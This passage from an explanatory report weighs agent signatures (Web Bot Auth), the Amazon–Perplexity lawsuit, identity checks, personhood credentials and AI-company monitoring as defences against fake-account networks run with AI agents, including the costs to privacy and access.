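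Meta's claim that its methods still work has the same weakness, since its reports cover only the operations it found. Outside tips provide a partial check. OpenAI's tip about the Burke Institute, for example, suggests that Meta's own systems had not yet identified that network. But tips can reveal only operations that someone else has noticed.

Researchers who plant a campaign themselves, as the Telegram researchers did, can count what a detector misses. The count covers only the kinds of campaign they thought to create, and outsiders can't include private evidence such as devices and payments. A platform could run the same test with that evidence by creating its own network and checking whether its investigators find it.

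## Can identity checks and signed agents do what detection cannot?

Identity checks and signed agents can't do this by themselves. A website can use a signature to identify which company's agent is visiting, but only if the agent provides one. An identity check can force an operator to find a real person for each fake account, but everyone else has to pass the check too. Monitoring by AI companies sometimes reveals an operation while its operator is still building it. Of the three measures, monitoring has the best evidence so far, because the companies' tips have led to the removal of fake accounts.

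### How an agent signs a request

Websites have usually recognised honest bots by the name they give or by their IP address. Any program can give a false name, and addresses at cloud companies pass from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works. Their September text is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, not yet a standard. The process has five steps:

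1. The company behind an agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs part of the request with the private key. It attaches the signature, an expiry time and the web address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address or uses a copy it saved earlier.
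4. The website checks the signature against the public key. A match means that somebody with the private key signed the request.
5. The website decides whether to admit, limit or refuse the agent.

A signature may cover only the name of the website the agent is visiting. Anyone who intercepts such a signature can reuse it on the same website until it expires, so the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

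A valid signature proves very little about the agent's purpose. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether the agent is harmless. A company with a bad reputation can publish new keys at a new address and start again.

The draft also advises against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track them. Thousands of customers may therefore share one company's signature. If an operator ran fake accounts through a commercial signed agent, the platform would see the same signature as for honest customers. The platform could complain to the agent's maker, which might be able to identify the customer responsible.

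### Who signs, and who stays silent

Large companies support Web Bot Auth, but few agents used it at the start of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

In May, Google published instructions for checking its signatures and said some of its agents were starting to sign their requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some requests from Google-Agent carry a signature. Search Engine Land reports that Google advises websites to keep checking names and addresses as well.

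According to Cloudflare, Amazon has adopted the protocol for AgentCore Browser, a service that gives developers' agents a browser. Cloudflare uses signatures to recognise agents (*The age of agents*), and its competitor Akamai supports them too. In October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that American Express would use the protocol to help shops identify trusted shopping agents. These announcements show that many websites could check a signature, but they don't show how much agent traffic carries one.

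An honest agent has a reason to sign, because websites often turn away agents that give their name without proof. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from popular websites under several names, from the same software and connection. When they used the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for a user, 21% of the sites refused the request and another 5% sent a different page from the one a browser received.

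The refusals depended on the name the program gave. Sites refused the AI names 18% to 28% of the time, an unknown bot 5.7% of the time and a program calling itself Firefox 0.5% of the time. Most of the refusals (88%) didn't appear in robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules on what bots may visit.

Proof of identity improved access. Chen and colleagues also requested pages through Anthropic's fetching service, which retrieved 77% of the pages that their imitation of it had failed to get. An IP address published by Anthropic identified the service, not a signature, so this is only indirect evidence for Web Bot Auth. But a signature should give a website at least as much assurance as an address.

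The same results show why signing can't expose a dishonest agent. A program that claims to be an ordinary browser avoids most of these refusals, so an operator has little to gain from signing. Wang and colleagues consider voluntary systems ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves. Meunier and Major write that a website that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". The website can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, because human visitors don't sign their requests.

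Signing could still reduce the number of agent visits a detector has to check. In the earlier example of a million visits, the detector flagged 9,500 agent visits, of which 475 came from fake accounts. If 80% of the honest agent visits were signed and the website exempted them, the detector would flag 2,280 agent visits, and the share from fake accounts would rise from 5% to 21%.

Signatures protect honest agents from suspicion, but the detector would still flag 9,900 visits by people it mistakes for agents. The share of all flags that come from fake accounts would therefore rise only from 2.7% to 4.3%.

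AI companies pay to manage the keys, and websites, or the companies that filter their traffic, pay to check signatures. People whose agents don't sign could be hurt more than these companies if websites begin to refuse all unsigned agents. There is no evidence that Web Bot Auth reduces fake accounts, which is unsurprising, since its purpose is to let honest agents identify themselves.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

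Amazon has tried to use the law to stop agents that don't identify themselves. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

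On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop and accused the company of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar Californian law.

A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and temporarily barred the assistant from the store. The appeals court paused that order the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

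The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but don't contact Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges therefore considered the user, not Perplexity, to have accessed the store.

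The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, so it does not establish a general right to send unidentified agents to websites. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or connects to a website from its maker's servers. The judges also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continued.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon believes Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the judges, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

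Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon said Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon evidently had some other way to recognise Muse, so sites can sometimes recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

Nobody in this dispute accuses Perplexity or Meta of running fake accounts. The ruling protects the maker of an agent because it treats the user as the visitor to the website, and in a fake-account network the user is the network's operator. A victory for Amazon might lead more companies to identify their agents, but it wouldn't persuade an operator who already breaks a platform's rules to identify theirs.

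### Phones, passkeys and identity documents

A platform can also ask for proof that a person is behind an account, whether that person or an agent operates it. The available checks prove quite different things.

| Check | What it shows | What it reveals about the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Someone can receive messages at that number | A phone number | Operators can buy codes cheaply |
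| Passkey | Someone controls a particular login credential | No name or document | One person can have several |
| Identity document and selfie | A face matches an official document | Name, date of birth and face | The data can leak, and some people have no documents |
| Personhood credential | Its holder hasn't already used it to join this website | A pseudonym | The holder can lend or sell it |

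Phone checks cost an operator about ten cents per account on many platforms. They also shut out people who have no phone of their own or don't want to give a company their number.

A passkey is a login credential that replaces a password and is stored on a phone, computer or security key. Okta, which sells login systems, recommends requiring one at sign-up and says it hasn't seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. That may only be because most services don't require passkeys, so fraudsters haven't needed to use them. Okta acknowledges that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening an account.

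Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk. But a platform that demands them learns the legal name of every user, including dissidents, victims of abuse and people who keep a pseudonymous account for a hobby. The records are also valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

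The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. A strict document check would exclude them but let in an operator who can pay people who have valid documents. The platform pays for each check, but honest users bear most of the burden because they greatly outnumber operators.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would let someone prove that they are a distinct human without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed the idea under that name in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), with two conditions. Each issuer should give a person only one credential, and nobody should be able to connect that person's activity on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer compare records.

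A person first visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they are real and haven't already received a credential. The issuer then approves a secret number on the person's phone without seeing it. When the person joins a website, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing why. Here it proves that the phone holds an approved secret, but not which one. The phone also calculates a pseudonym for that website:

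*pseudonym = f(secret, website)*

The function *f* always gives the same pseudonym for the same secret and website, so the website will detect anyone who tries to join twice. Each website gets a different pseudonym, and nobody can work out the secret from a pseudonym. A platform that allows several accounts per person, as X does, could let each credential produce a fixed number of pseudonyms.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so if a website accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts. Accepting only one issuer would avoid this, but that issuer could then decide who can take part online.

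World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, runs the best-known system of this kind. It scans a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. World launched in the United States in May 2025, and the owner of the dating app Tinder announced a trial of World's credential in Japan that spring. Also in May, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, because it had not obtained valid consent. Websites that accept the credential don't see people's irises, but people still have to trust the organisation that scans them.

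European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the largest platforms must accept it when a user chooses to log in with it. The wallet can prove a single fact, such as a person's age, without revealing the rest of a document. The law allows pseudonyms but doesn't limit people to one account per website, so the wallet isn't a personhood credential, though it could support one.

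### Renting a real person

The main weakness of any check on a person is that the person can sell the result. Xu and Li point out that automated programs can also use valid account credentials. A personhood credential shows that a human took part when the account was opened, but an agent could do everything after that. This helps an operator who rents strangers' credentials as much as it helps honest people who want an assistant to post for them.

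Renting a credential would still raise the operator's costs. In the earlier invented example, an agent-run account cost $5 to create and age and $3 a month to run. Suppose the operator also has to rent a credential from someone for $20.

| Account survives | Monthly cost without a credential | Monthly cost with a rented credential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $4 | $8 |
| 2.5 months | $5 | $13 |

Halving an account's life now adds $5 a month to its cost instead of $1. A ban costs the operator more because the same credential can't open a replacement account, so the operator has to find another person. This is the strongest argument for personhood credentials, since it makes a platform's existing detection more effective.

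The effect of a personhood check depends heavily on the size of the network. At $20 per person, the group behind the 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan would have needed 575,000 people and $11.5 million, while the Iranian network with 35 accounts would have needed 35 people and $700. A check could do much more against mass fraud than against a small, government-backed influence campaign.

People who don't use a platform lose nothing by renting out their credential for it, and even a small payment may attract someone with very little money. An operator could also get credentials by threatening people, or by misusing their data as the sales agent in the Indian SIM card case allegedly did.

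Personhood checks would also make mistaken bans worse for honest users. Someone banned by mistake can normally open another account, but a personhood check would keep them out until they won an appeal. No published study appears to compare the number of fake accounts on a platform before and after it adopted personhood checks, so the case for them still rests on arguments about cost.

### What AI companies can see

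An AI company may notice an operation before any of the fake accounts post, as Anthropic did with the stockpile of apparently unused accounts in one customer's project. A social network would have had much less evidence.

The Kenyan case shows why companies need each other's information. It began when OpenAI, which knew the person's history, tipped off Anthropic, which could see the current requests. OpenAI's earlier dealings with the person had evidently not ended the activity, and Anthropic might have taken longer to notice it without the tip.

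The requests were fairly ordinary, since marketing agencies also order short posts in batches. The political posts were deceptive because the plan was to pass them off as the spontaneous opinions of many people. An AI company that judged only the wording would either miss such cases or flag a lot of honest advertising.

AI companies also send tips to platforms, which can then remove the accounts. Meta removed the fake think tank's 15 accounts after hearing from OpenAI. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". These cases are the most direct evidence that any of the three measures reduces fake accounts, but the numbers are small, and the cases don't show how many operators carried on elsewhere. When an AI company bans a customer, any accounts that customer already runs on social networks stay up until the platforms find them.

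### Identity checks for AI customers

A ban works better if the customer can't come back under another name. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such a check can help the company recognise a banned person, but it can't reveal what a new customer intends. The Istanbul firm that built the Malaysian election platform was a real company, so its staff could presumably have passed the check.

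Resellers weaken the check further. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising access to AI models, often at 70% to 90% below the subscription price. Some pool many accounts and pass customers' requests through whichever one is available, so the AI company sees the reseller's accounts, not the person writing the prompts. One reseller had 872 active users in 2026, and Okta believes the Chinese-language part of this market is much larger.

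Many of these buyers want a discount or live where the company doesn't offer its service, so a resold account is poor evidence of an influence operation. But a reseller can hide an influence operator among these buyers. Stealing a company's access key hides an attacker in a similar way, because the requests appear to come from the victim.

Stricter monitoring and identity checks could also push more operators towards downloaded models, which AI companies can't monitor. Platforms would still see the accounts.

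AI companies pay for the investigators, but all their customers lose some privacy. To find a few operators, a company has to examine the activity of a very large number of people, some of whom use these services to discuss their health, work or politics. Sharing leads adds another risk, because one company's mistaken suspicion can lead others to suspect the same person.

Some signals also single out whole regions. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones as part of its effort against resellers, and later said it would remove the system because it had developed other detection methods. Time zones may help to find resellers, but hundreds of millions of people in those time zones have no connection to reselling.
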